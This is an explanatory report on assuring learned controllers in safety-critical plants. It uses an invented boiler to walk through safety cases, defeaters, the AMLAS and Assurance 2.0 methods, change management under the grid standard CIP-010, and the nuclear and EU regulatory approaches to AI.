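The owners of the hypothetical boiler now have a calculation for the burner trip, network tests, simulator results and perhaps some proofs about the neural network. Different people produced these for different reasons, and none of them alone shows that the boiler is safe enough to run. The owners can combine them in a safety case, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a body of evidence with a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. With a learned controller, both the context and the controller tend to change, so the owners also need a way to keep the argument up to date.

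### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the burner trip fails on at most two demands in 1,000". *Evidence* is a record that helps show whether a claim is true, such as yearly test results. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. Many engineers draw all three as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and assumptions beside the claims they apply to.

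A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

- A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to think a claim false. The case claims one trip a year, but the boiler's log shows three in one winter.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on evidence. The simulator behind the estimate of one trip a year understates pressure peaks.
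- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the step from evidence to claim. The supplier has a genuine certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and offers it as proof that the controller is safe. But Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, point out that such an audit does not validate the safety of the system that the company manages.

### A safety case for the boiler

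The top claim might read: "Excess pressure ruptures the boiler at most twice in 100,000 years while version 1 of the learned controller runs at loads above 30%, with the present burner, fuel and customers." The supporting argument is that a rupture requires a demand, a failed trip and a failed relief valve.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The trip faces at most one demand a year | Hazard analysis, tests of the PLC's limits, simulated load drops and cold starts, trips counted during limited live control |
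| 2. The trip's PFD is at most 0.002 | Failure rates of its parts, yearly test records |
| 3. The relief valve's PFD is at most 0.01 | Inspection and test records |
| 4. No single cause disables two of the controller, trip and relief valve | Failure analysis, network tests, inspection of the boiler house |

Multiplying the first three figures gives 0.00002 ruptures a year, which is exactly the tolerable rate.

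A reviewer then points out that scale buildup could block the connections of both the trip and the relief valve. Multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, so the calculated rate is too low. If scale causes 1% of the trip's failures, the rate doubles.

The engineers answer by testing the trip every six months instead of every year. Hidden faults then last half as long, so the trip's PFD falls to 0.001, and the rate becomes

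0.001 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.00002 a year.

The test has to apply real pressure at the boiler connection, because an electrical test signal would bypass the blockage. The engineers also rewrite claim 4 to include the shared cause. The 1% comes from inspection records, so some doubt remains. If the true figure were 2%, the boiler would rupture three times in 100,000 years and the top claim would be false.

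### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York's AMLAS method produces the part of the case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to programs that learn by trial and error, as a boiler controller might. It has six stages:

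1. *Scoping.* The team decides which safety requirements the component has to meet, whatever technology it uses. Conventional equipment can reduce the burden, so the boiler's controller only has to keep demands on the trip down to one a year.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates these into properties that developers can measure, always including performance and robustness. Imrie and colleagues recommend judging sequences of commands, since a single command rarely shows whether behaviour is safe. They also have the team flag any requirement that conflicts with the program's goal. At the boiler, this would be the pressure margin, because a smaller margin saves fuel.
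3. *Data management.* The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the developers may not see the data for final verification. A program that learns in a simulator has no fixed data set, so Imrie and colleagues substitute plans for training, internal testing and verification, and apply the four criteria to the simulator.
4. *Model learning.* The developers train several candidates, test them, choose one and record their reasons.
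5. *Verification.* People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data, prove properties of it, or both. Each requirement needs at least one such check.
6. *Deployment.* The team connects the model to the real system, tests it in realistic scenarios, and lists the errors it expects along with the system's response to each. The team must repeat this stage for every update.

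AMLAS deals with doubt mostly by making it explicit. Its argument diagrams mark where someone has to justify confidence in the data or the training, and the team must write down its assumptions and trade-offs. The largest assumption, made at stage 1, is that the component was given the right safety requirements. If those requirements overlook the hospital disconnecting, the team could complete all six stages well and still produce an unsafe controller.

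York's companion method, SACE, addresses this gap by deriving the requirements from an analysis of the whole system in its surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as an eight-stage process that sits above AMLAS. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE is iterative and meant for environments that are complex but known. A boiler house fits that description fairly well, but the customers on its heating network may not. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the whole system.

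An AMLAS safety case requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for one component of a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 items of evidence from the process. For a boiler controller backed by a conventional trip, the owners could reasonably shorten many of these documents. They should still keep developers and verifiers separate, because this takes little effort and the separation is hard to restore once the developers have seen the test data.

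### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby focus on finding and answering doubts about the safety case. They prefer deductive arguments, in which the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. This makes hidden assumptions easier to find. The boiler's multiplication is deductive only with an added claim about shared causes, and writing that claim down led the reviewer to the scale. The finished case also records the doubts, or defeaters, that the team has answered, so that later readers can check the answers.

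*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that while a defeater is open, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The team has to refute the defeater, change the system, or openly accept the defeater as residual doubt. To avoid wasted work, the team should start with doubts that could invalidate the whole case. For example, if nobody can show that the boiler's fallback controller works, there is little point in spending months on the balance of the training data.

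### How well safety cases work

Direct measurements of whether safety cases prevent accidents are hard to find. Paterson and colleagues point to the long use of safety cases in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power, and to the standards that now require them. This shows that regulators find safety cases useful, but not that they make plants safer.

Confirmation bias is the obvious worry, because the people who write the safety case usually want the system approved. Defenders of Assurance 2.0 accept this. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends actively searching for defeaters, including by constructing counter-cases, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a defeater in its own right. Such a search should find problems like the one in the October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.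 As Surve and colleagues recount, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped and then, as programmed, pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Anyone arguing that pulling over after a collision is safe would have needed to address the possibility that someone was under the car.

Reviewers also disagree. Surve and colleagues built software that always gives the same result for the same audit entries, but note that independent assessors might not make the same entries. Expert judgement can vary even on narrow questions. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct diagnoses by discussion instead of majority vote. Simple agreement figures can hide the problem. Suppose two reviewers each accept 40 of the boiler's 50 claims and agree on 40 of them. Their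 agreement rate is 80%, but they agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them rejected.

Confidence figures for a whole safety case deserve the most suspicion. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the boiler's four supporting claims, confidence that all four are true lies between 80% and 95%, depending on how the doubts are related, which usually nobody knows. For a case with 34 such claims, the figure would be 17% if the doubts were independent and 95% if the claims were either all true or all false.

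*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another measure, the *Baconian probability*, which gives the number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the case) beside the total. It does not define how much confidence each resolution adds. A lazy team that finds only five defeaters and resolves them all scores 5|5, while a thorough team that finds 20 might score 18|20. Results also depend on how assurance is defined. In an audit of a fictional company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles, Surve and colleagues found that 89.9% of entries conformed to ISO/IEC 42001. Only 34.3% of the conforming entries met the study's definition of high assurance, and that share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions.

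The defenders largely concede this point. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls calculating confidence a research topic and often settles for the verdict "adequate", while *Automating Semantic Analysis* argues that no single measure can express confidence. That seems right. The precision of the trip's PFD is justified because the figure comes from counted failures of similar parts, whereas a statement that the whole safety case is "92% certain" is an opinion.

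### Which changes invalidate evidence

Adelard lists the effect of changes over time as one of the assurance problems particular to AI. A practical way to handle a change is to treat it as a new defeater and trace which claims in the safety case it affects.

| Change at the invented boiler | Evidence that no longer counts in full | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier retrains the controller | Tests, proofs and operating record of the old version | Trip and relief valve figures, PLC limits |
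| New pressure sensor | The 0.3 bar error allowance, tests with the old sensor's noise and delay | Fuel valve timings |
| New burner or fuel | Maximum pressure rise, takeover time, simulator checks | Network separation |
| A second hospital joins the network | Frequency of large load drops, operating domain | Trip's PFD |
| Slow drift, such as fouled boiler tubes | Match between the training data and the plant | Trip's PFD, if its own connection is clear |

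For the change in the first row, the engineers search the safety case for every item that depends on the controller and find that claim 1, at most one demand a year, has lost its support. Claims 2 and 3 are still supported, and so is claim 4 if the update didn't affect any shared equipment. The monitor's threshold of 17.7 bar also remains valid, provided the engineers derived the maximum pressure rise from the boiler's physics. The top claim is unsupported until claim 1 has new evidence, so the boiler should run on the old version or the conventional loop until then.

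Drift is harder to notice than a planned change because nobody decides to make it. Fouled tubes, for example, slow heat transfer while every reading stays within its usual range, so checking only the inputs would miss the problem. The owners should also compare the pressure their plant model predicts with the actual pressure.

### Regression tests, thresholds and rollback

A regression test gives the old and new versions the same situations and compares their commands, so engineers can study the cases where they differ most. Passing a situation that the old version failed proves little by itself because, as Hawkins and colleagues warn, developers can get a model to handle any single example by adding it to the training data, without fixing the wider class of failure. Engineers therefore also need to test each new version on situations its developers have never seen. If it handles 300 such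 load drops without a dangerous command, the owners can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100 similar events.

Each update also restarts the operating record. Three months of faultless operation alone supports only the claim that a version causes fewer than 12 dangerous commands a year. An owner who accepts a new version every quarter will never collect three years of experience with any version. It is often better to refuse an update that doesn't fix a safety problem.

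After approval, the owners need thresholds, fixed in advance, for returning to conventional control:

| Signal | Threshold at the invented boiler |
|---|---|
| Demands on the trip | Two within three months |
| Takeovers by the monitor | Ten in a month, if four is normal |
| Pressure above the model's prediction | More than 0.4 bar |
| Controller version | Any unapproved difference |

If the true rate is one demand a year, two or more will occur in the same quarter about 2.6% of the time by chance. If the rate rises to ten a year, this threshold will detect the increase in about 71% of quarters. Because this is slow, the table also includes the monitor's takeovers, which happen more often and so give earlier warning.

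Rollback means restoring the previous version, together with the settings and data processing it was tested with. Staff should practise it before they need it. Rollback helps when an update caused the problem, but it is the wrong response to drift because the older version learned from even older data. When drift is the cause, the boiler should go back to the conventional loop.

### Silent updates and the US grid rule CIP-010

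An owner can follow these steps only after learning that something has changed. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that a supplier can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the configuration baseline that US grid operators must keep. The text of the baseline rule mostly supports this claim.

*CIP-010-4*, a North American grid reliability standard from NERC, applies to computer systems with a high or medium impact on the bulk electric grid. Operators must record each system's operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software and its version, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. The list does not mention model parameters, prompts or data sources.

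| Change to an AI tool | Does the baseline change? |
|---|---|
| Supplier's new software version, installed on the operator's computer | Yes |
| New model parameters loaded into the same software version | Unclear; the operator could count them as custom software |
| New model on the supplier's own servers | No |
| New prompt or data source | No, unless it changes a listed item such as an open port |

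Even when a change alters the baseline, the operator only has to confirm that it has not harmed the required cyber security controls. The procedure does not require the operator to check whether the new model gives worse advice. The rule is meant to stop unauthorized changes from compromising grid systems, not to assure AI.

The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, does not close the gap. It drops the list of five items and instead requires operators to authorize changes that alter the behaviour of a cyber security control. A model update that changes only the recommendations on an operator's screen would not need authorization under this rule. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order from the US federal energy regulator, approved the new version in March 2026, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. Operators may switch earlier, starting six months after the order took effect.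 Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026.

The new version also requires monitoring for unauthorized changes on high-impact systems at least every 35 days, but only "per system capability". NERC gives the example of a "black box" device that cannot perform a required action, so the operator chooses an equally effective substitute. FERC worried that operators could claim this exception without regulators knowing, and ordered NERC to set criteria for it and require reports. A sealed AI product could plausibly be such a device.

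Operators can close most of the gap themselves. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) says that they remain responsible for showing compliance even when a supplier runs the system, and that they may need the supplier's documents overnight during an audit. The contract should guarantee access to those documents, fix the model version, require notice of any change and keep the old version available. A fixed learned controller should give exactly the same outputs for the same inputs, so testing it every night on the same few hundred inputs would expose most silent updates. An AI agent's answers vary, so its test must allow for some variation in the number of failures. If the agent fails four of 200 standard requests on average, ten or more failures would occur by chance on fewer than one night in 100.

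### Can anyone certify a controller that keeps learning?

If a controller changes after every command, the owners cannot certify it as a component by any of these methods. Under AMLAS, a controller that acts once a minute would have to go through the deployment stage 1,440 times a day. The boiler would run almost as well with less frequent updates, so a sensible compromise is to let a copy of the controller learn alongside the live plant and release a frozen version perhaps once a year, after the full set of tests.

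The owners could also try to certify the boiler while assuming nothing about how often the controller calls on the trip. In the worst case, demands come so often that every hidden fault in the trip meets one almost immediately. Half-yearly tests no longer help, and dangerous events get past the trip as fast as it develops faults. A PFD of 0.001 with those tests corresponds to 0.004 faults a year, so the rupture rate would be

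0.004 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.00008 a year,

four times the tolerable rate. A trip with at most one dangerous fault in 1,000 years would meet the target at any demand rate, as long as constant use did not wear it out. So an assessor could in principle approve a boiler with a controller that never stops learning, but only against excess pressure. Low water and every other hazard that the controller can influence would need protection built to the same assumption, and the operators would have to tolerate a boiler that might trip every day.

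## What nuclear regulators ask for

The owners of the hypothetical boiler must still convince a regulator that their safety case is sound. Nuclear regulators have published the fullest account of the evidence they would want about AI. So far they have mostly kept their existing rules for computers and left operators to show how a trained model meets them.

### Goals in Britain, detailed guides in the United States

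British law mostly states what the operator of a nuclear site must achieve and leaves the method open. The operator must show the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety, so meeting a numerical target is not enough. If the hypothetical boiler were on a nuclear site, its operator might meet the limit of two ruptures in 100,000 years and still have to explain why the pressure margin had not been widened. The operator would also have to compare the learned controller with conventional alternatives, which ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) recommends for AI systems.

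The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more detailed rules. Hundreds of Regulatory Guides accompany its regulations and describe methods that its staff will accept. An applicant who follows a guide knows much of what the reviewers will look for, but a guide for conventional software may be little help with a neural network.

ONR argues that goal-setting law accommodates new technology better, because detailed legislation, standards and guidance often need time to mature. British operators still face this problem, though. Adelard found little wrong with ONR's general principles in an earlier study for the regulator (2021), but much uncertainty about how to apply the guidance beneath them to machine learning.

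### Production excellence and independent checks

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors how to judge a computer that performs a safety function. Because such systems are too complex for the usual reliability calculations, ONR asks for a justification in two parts, which it calls "legs".

*Production excellence* means that the makers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system. They need to show that they followed accepted design practice, used modern quality management and tested every function, and that people who did not design the system validated it. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks on the finished product by a team independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods. If these checks reveal a significant number of faults, the faults have to be corrected,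 and the operator has to re-examine the production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

Without a robust justification, ONR generally accepts no claim better than a PFD of about 0.3. Suppose a neural network decided when to trip the invented boiler's burner, and nobody could justify a better figure. With one demand a year and a relief valve PFD of 0.01, the expected rupture rate would be

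1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 a year,

which is 150 times the tolerable rate. Even with both legs in place, ONR considers 0.0001 the best PFD that an operator can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating that figure by testing, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 tests without a failure.

ONR applies similar limits to a computer-based control system if the operator claims fewer than 0.3 failures a year for it. The boiler's learned controller is assumed to cause one demand a year, so it would fall outside this rule, and the burner trip would have to provide the protection. A supplier who claimed 0.1 failures a year would need to justify that figure. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several small claims for low-grade computer systems. Together, those systems should be credited with no more than about a tenfold risk reduction in any one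 accident sequence, so the boiler's owners could not claim tenfold for each of two runtime monitors.

Adelard's 2021 study lists questions that both legs raise for machine learning. The right-hand column applies them to the boiler.

| What ONR asks for | Difficulty with a neural network | Possible evidence for the invented controller |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted development standards | The standards are new, and it is unclear what following them demonstrates | Records of each stage of the University of York's AMLAS method |
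| A checked specification | Part of the specification is embedded in the training data | A review of the load drops and cold starts in the data |
| Tests of every function | One function has an enormous number of possible inputs | Simulated events across the whole operating domain |
| A searching independent analysis of the product | Reading the code reveals little about the trained parameters | A second team runs two verification tools on the network |
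| Statistical tests | It is unclear how to apply them to machine learning | Thousands of simulated load drops, as varied as those in service |

The evidence in the right-hand column would help, but there is no agreed way to decide how much is enough. Adelard traces this to a weakness in the approach to ordinary software. Standards recommend certain techniques for more critical systems because experts have seen them work, but little theory connects a technique to a particular level of reliability. Experts have no comparable experience with neural networks. Adelard also found several interpretations of how the two legs fit together. In one, each leg should show by itself that the system is fit for use. In another, the first leg covers only the quality of the process, and the second has to show fitness for use. A learned controller with a good test record but a poorly documented training process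 might pass the second leg and fail the first.

The requirement to check the finished product also makes updates laborious. If the boiler's supplier retrained the network, the independent team would have to examine it as a new product. The team would need the supplier's cooperation, since ONR notes that some analyses need access to the code. For a network, the team would probably also need the parameters and the training records.

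By 2026 nobody had fully answered these questions. Adelard still considered AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, and thought that some safety-critical uses might not be feasible at all. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), it was particularly doubtful about models that keep learning in service, because an operator would have to show that every possible change in their behaviour was safe. Adelard thought this was probably infeasible in most cases.

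### The British sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together before anyone applies for permission. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, by ONR and the Environment Agency, describes a 2023 pilot that was the first in the nuclear industry worldwide. The pilot considered two proposals, one using AI and plant data to support claims about the structural integrity of components, and the other using AI to help operate robots inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material. The participants concluded that operators should introduce AI in phases and analyse the hazards of each use. They also advised operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate whenever an AI moves to a new task.

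The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with government funding. ONR worked with the Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The industrial partners were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and NNB Generation Company, which is responsible for the new Hinkley Point C power station. The University of York and the testing company TÜV SÜD contributed expertise.

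The participants examined two uses of image analysis, weld inspection and the characterisation of nuclear waste, the second of which covered two different tasks:

| Task | What the AI does | Check on the AI | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sorts radiographs into cleared and defective, then grades the defects | A radiographer reviews the serious defects and a sample of the cleared films | Detect 90% of defects that need action, shown with 95% confidence |
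| Sludge storage | Estimates from video how runny the waste is | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container | Judge at least two of every three drops of sludge correctly |
| Waste sorting | Picks out specific items | A gamma detector without AI checks those items | Sort faster, with no waste sent to the wrong category |

None of these systems controlled a reactor, and all of them stop learning before use. The industry is interested in them because of the potential savings, which Sellafield has publicly estimated at £100 million to £500 million for the sludge project.

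The weld target is the current industry standard, and an AI that found 29 test defects in a row would meet it. An AI that barely met the target would miss one serious defect in ten. Having the radiographer re-examine one in 20 of the cleared films would catch only about 5% of the missed defects. ONR therefore asks operators to weigh missed defects, which threaten safety, against false alarms, which cause unnecessary work. The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so their tests give little evidence of how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

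AI waste sorting needs further development. The current manual process sends nothing to the wrong category, while the AI detects about 80% of the items it should find. The gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out, so it may miss those the AI overlooks. The training data for the sludge project did not yet exist.

### What the sandbox found

The workshops used a mock safety case with three claims: the requirements are adequate, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The findings, which ONR collected in an annex, show why each claim is harder to support for AI.

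The first claim is weaker when the requirements are incomplete, as they often are for a trained model. Writing good requirements takes people who know both AI and the plant, and ONR found that the nuclear sector has few of them. An operator that buys an AI system still needs this knowledge. ONR expects the buyer to be an "intelligent customer", able to assess the product and understand how it can fail, because the operator remains legally accountable whatever its contract says. Suppliers may resist handing over the evidence needed for that assessment because they regard models and training data as their intellectual property.

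For the second claim, ONR expects each application to define its own framework of evidence in the near term, in proportion to the AI's role and risk. This can be harder when manufacturing is good, because few welds have serious defects and so there are few examples to learn from. Developers may need to borrow data from other applications or generate synthetic images, and should decide early whether such data are suitable. ONR also found that a model with one narrow task is easier to check than generative AI. A radiographer can look at a weld image and see whether the model was right, whereas an AI that performs many tasks needs many kinds of check.

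The third claim depends on how the operator handles change. ONR wants a procedure for judging how far each change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour and the safety functions that depend on it, rather than complete revalidation every time. ONR also suggests starting with stricter controls and relaxing any that prove unnecessary. Designers have to plan for this, because a plant built around a particular AI may have no room for extra checks.

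The findings on human supervision partly conflict with older nuclear practice. ONR wants clear roles for people and AI, and training that helps users recognize unreliable outputs. But under its general principles, designers should minimize reliance on human action to keep a plant safe, and protection against fast-acting faults should need no human intervention, usually for 30 minutes. Adelard pointed out in 2021 that using an operator as the safety backup for an AI may go against these principles. A clear example would be an operator at the invented boiler who had to stop the learned controller within seconds of a load drop.

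ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. This conclusion is modest, because the participants had limited information and discussed mock safety cases instead of complete ones. Whether each system can meet the requirements depends on its detailed design and use. ONR says the findings are not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team will make any future decisions about AI systems.

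### The US gap study and what followed

The NRC began a review of its own rules in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. The review covered the regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, and according to NRC it found the framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. It also identified 71 guides with potential gaps, fewer than one in seven. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories:

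| Category of gap | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The procedure tells an operator to open a valve that an AI now opens |
| Special computations | An AI predicts a pipe's remaining life, which engineers used to calculate from physics |
| Testing before and during start-up | The test programme covers the pumps but not the AI that runs them |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Air-quality rules apply to a control room that may have no staff |
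| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | A yearly inspection finds worn parts but not model drift |
| Software for critical applications | Reviewers are supposed to trace each requirement to lines of code |
| Support for radiation safety | An AI estimates a worker's dose |
| Training and human factors | Operators practise for pump failures but not for AI errors |

The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, recommended general guides for problems that recur across these categories. The guides would cover data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and documentation of AI calculations and predictions. The institute also suggested studying other federal agencies' work and running a pilot programme. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

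In September 2025 an NRC working group reported on nine ways to respond. It preferred five kinds of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for NRC staff to a single Regulatory Guide for all AI. It considered new rulemaking, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, and making no change less desirable. The group recommended that each technical area choose the kind of guidance that suits it. Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. He recommends that applicants talk to the agency and share drafts before they apply.

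Progress since then has been mainly research and discussion. In March 2026 NRC staff and two national laboratories presented a draft report on a trial safety analysis of machine learning for monitoring the condition of equipment. In May the NRC sought a contractor to list current and planned uses of AI in reactors, compare their cyber risks with the NRC's existing security guide, and draft a framework for assessing AI. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* gives the contract's ceiling as $250,000, a small sum for this much work.

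According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, a public workshop followed on 15 September 2026 to give an update on the agency's own use of AI, regulatory readiness and industry projects. The NRC's public summary of this work, which the agency last reviewed on 5 November 2026, listed no AI-specific guidance for operators.

The NRC now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 required the new term and that it refers to the same technologies. A recent NRC document about "SI" may therefore concern a simple program that sorts weld images.

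### International principles and exercises

In September 2024 ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission issued joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They advise developers to build on existing engineering practice, consider the people and organizations involved, design the whole system with the AI's weaknesses in mind, manage the AI throughout its life, and document the case for its safety. They also sort AI systems by autonomy and by the significance of a failure. Adelard later extended this approach in its grading tables. The principles list the subjects an operator should cover but do not set a threshold for acceptance.

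Eleven regulators and technical organizations, including those of Britain, Canada, China and South Korea, have also extended their common position on safety software to AI. That position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), states that its requirements "remain applicable" to machine learning, although none of its 26 chapters is devoted to the subject. The NRC attends the group's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

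The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ran an exercise in which regulators, operators and technologists from several countries examined an AI that looks for anomalies in a power station's live data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they saw considerable value in early warnings but regarded technical justification as an unsolved problem. They suggested independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions covered by its training.

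The participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, much as the invented boiler's controller saves fuel by running closer to 20 bar. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use. Options included checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. They did not think a clear explanation from the AI would be enough where the safety consequences were high.

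### Approvals so far

Neither ONR's sandbox report nor NRC's November 2026 summary mentions approval of AI for a nuclear safety function or reactor control. Regulators in other countries may have granted such approval, but ONR says the industry has few operational uses of AI, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Idaho National Laboratory cited no specific approval for the July 2026 experiment in which a learned model adjusted a control rod at Purdue University's research reactor.

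Approvals may be scarce because researchers have not yet identified suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences, according to ONR's summary of research it commissioned. The same research found that operators could use AI successfully in many applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR now sees signs that suitable system designs may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some of these applications. The most promising route to approval for now is therefore to place conventional protection around the AI and ask the regulator to judge the whole system.

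### AI-specific or technology-neutral rules

In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders accuses the NRC of a "category error" for treating AI largely as another software component. He argues that AI learns, changes and fails differently from deterministic software, so safety-critical AI needs its own regulation. He takes the NRC's recent research as an implicit admission of this.

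The argument is strongest on how AI fails, since ONR itself says that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software and that developers cannot always define its behaviour in advance. The argument is weaker on how AI systems change over time, at least for networks that stop learning before use. The NRC's research also does not show that the agency now favours AI-specific rules, because only months earlier its working group had placed new rulemaking among the less desirable options.

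Regulators who favour technology-neutral rules can point out that a rule written for one kind of AI may soon be out of date. The larger difficulty is that an AI-specific rule would not give operators a method for showing that a system is safe. If nobody can demonstrate that a neural network trips a reactor reliably enough, a rule requiring that demonstration would keep the network out of service. So would ALARP, because the operator could not make its safety case.

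AI-specific rules, such as a flat ban on continued learning in safety systems, would be easier to enforce than technology-neutral rules, which leave inspectors to judge each proposal on its merits. That takes expertise, which ONR found to be scarce in the sector. Saunders reports that the US administration proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 positions. Such a cut would hurt a regulator that relies on expert judgement more than one that enforces simple prohibitions.

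Applicants can reduce the uncertainty under either system. The task force requires the operator and the regulator to agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of a project. The plan sets out what evidence the operator will produce, when, and how it supports the safety case. For a learned controller, the best time to agree on it is before training begins, while the developers can still change the data they collect and set some aside for the independent team.

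## Rules and certificates for power, water and industrial plants

Outside the nuclear sector, a single regulator seldom reviews a plant's whole safety case before start-up. In the European Union, product law would cover the hypothetical heating plant's boiler, and the AI Act would cover some of its AI. In the United States, the rules would depend on whether the plant supplied the grid, treated water or handled dangerous chemicals. Most certificates that AI suppliers offer are voluntary, and few concern how a trained model behaves.

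### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and a plant's AI can fall into this class in two ways. The *infrastructure route* covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explains the *product route*, which covers AI that is a safety component of a product already regulated by other EU law, or is itself such a product, if that law requires an outside assessment. Large steam boilers are one such product because they are pressure equipment.

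Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union redefined in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under this amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only to optimize performance in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

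The boiler's learned controller is a borderline case. Its stated purpose is to save fuel, and a conventional trip protects the boiler if the controller fails. But a failure could still raise the pressure towards the limit, and the trip does not work every time. The new definition does not specify whether to take the other protections into account when judging the danger.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, suggests that independent protection counts in the owner's favour:

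| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline whose safety systems work independently |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; warnings of a coming outage; forecasts of grid imbalance |

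Some high-risk systems are hard to tell apart from excluded ones. An AI that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it merely "enriches" an operator's decisions. The Commission excludes the imbalance forecast because it has no direct link to harm, but accepts that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability.

It is also unclear whether AI used for ordinary control counts as a safety component under the Act. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity but not being necessary for it to function. This description fits a burner trip and would exclude most controllers. Yet the Commission's road examples include an AI that adjusts traffic lights, which is ordinary control.

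*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure route a "narrow gateway". The plant must also count as critical infrastructure, which the Austrian regulator RTR treats as a separate question. A boiler probably qualifies if it heats a hospital district, but probably not if it heats only its owner's warehouse.

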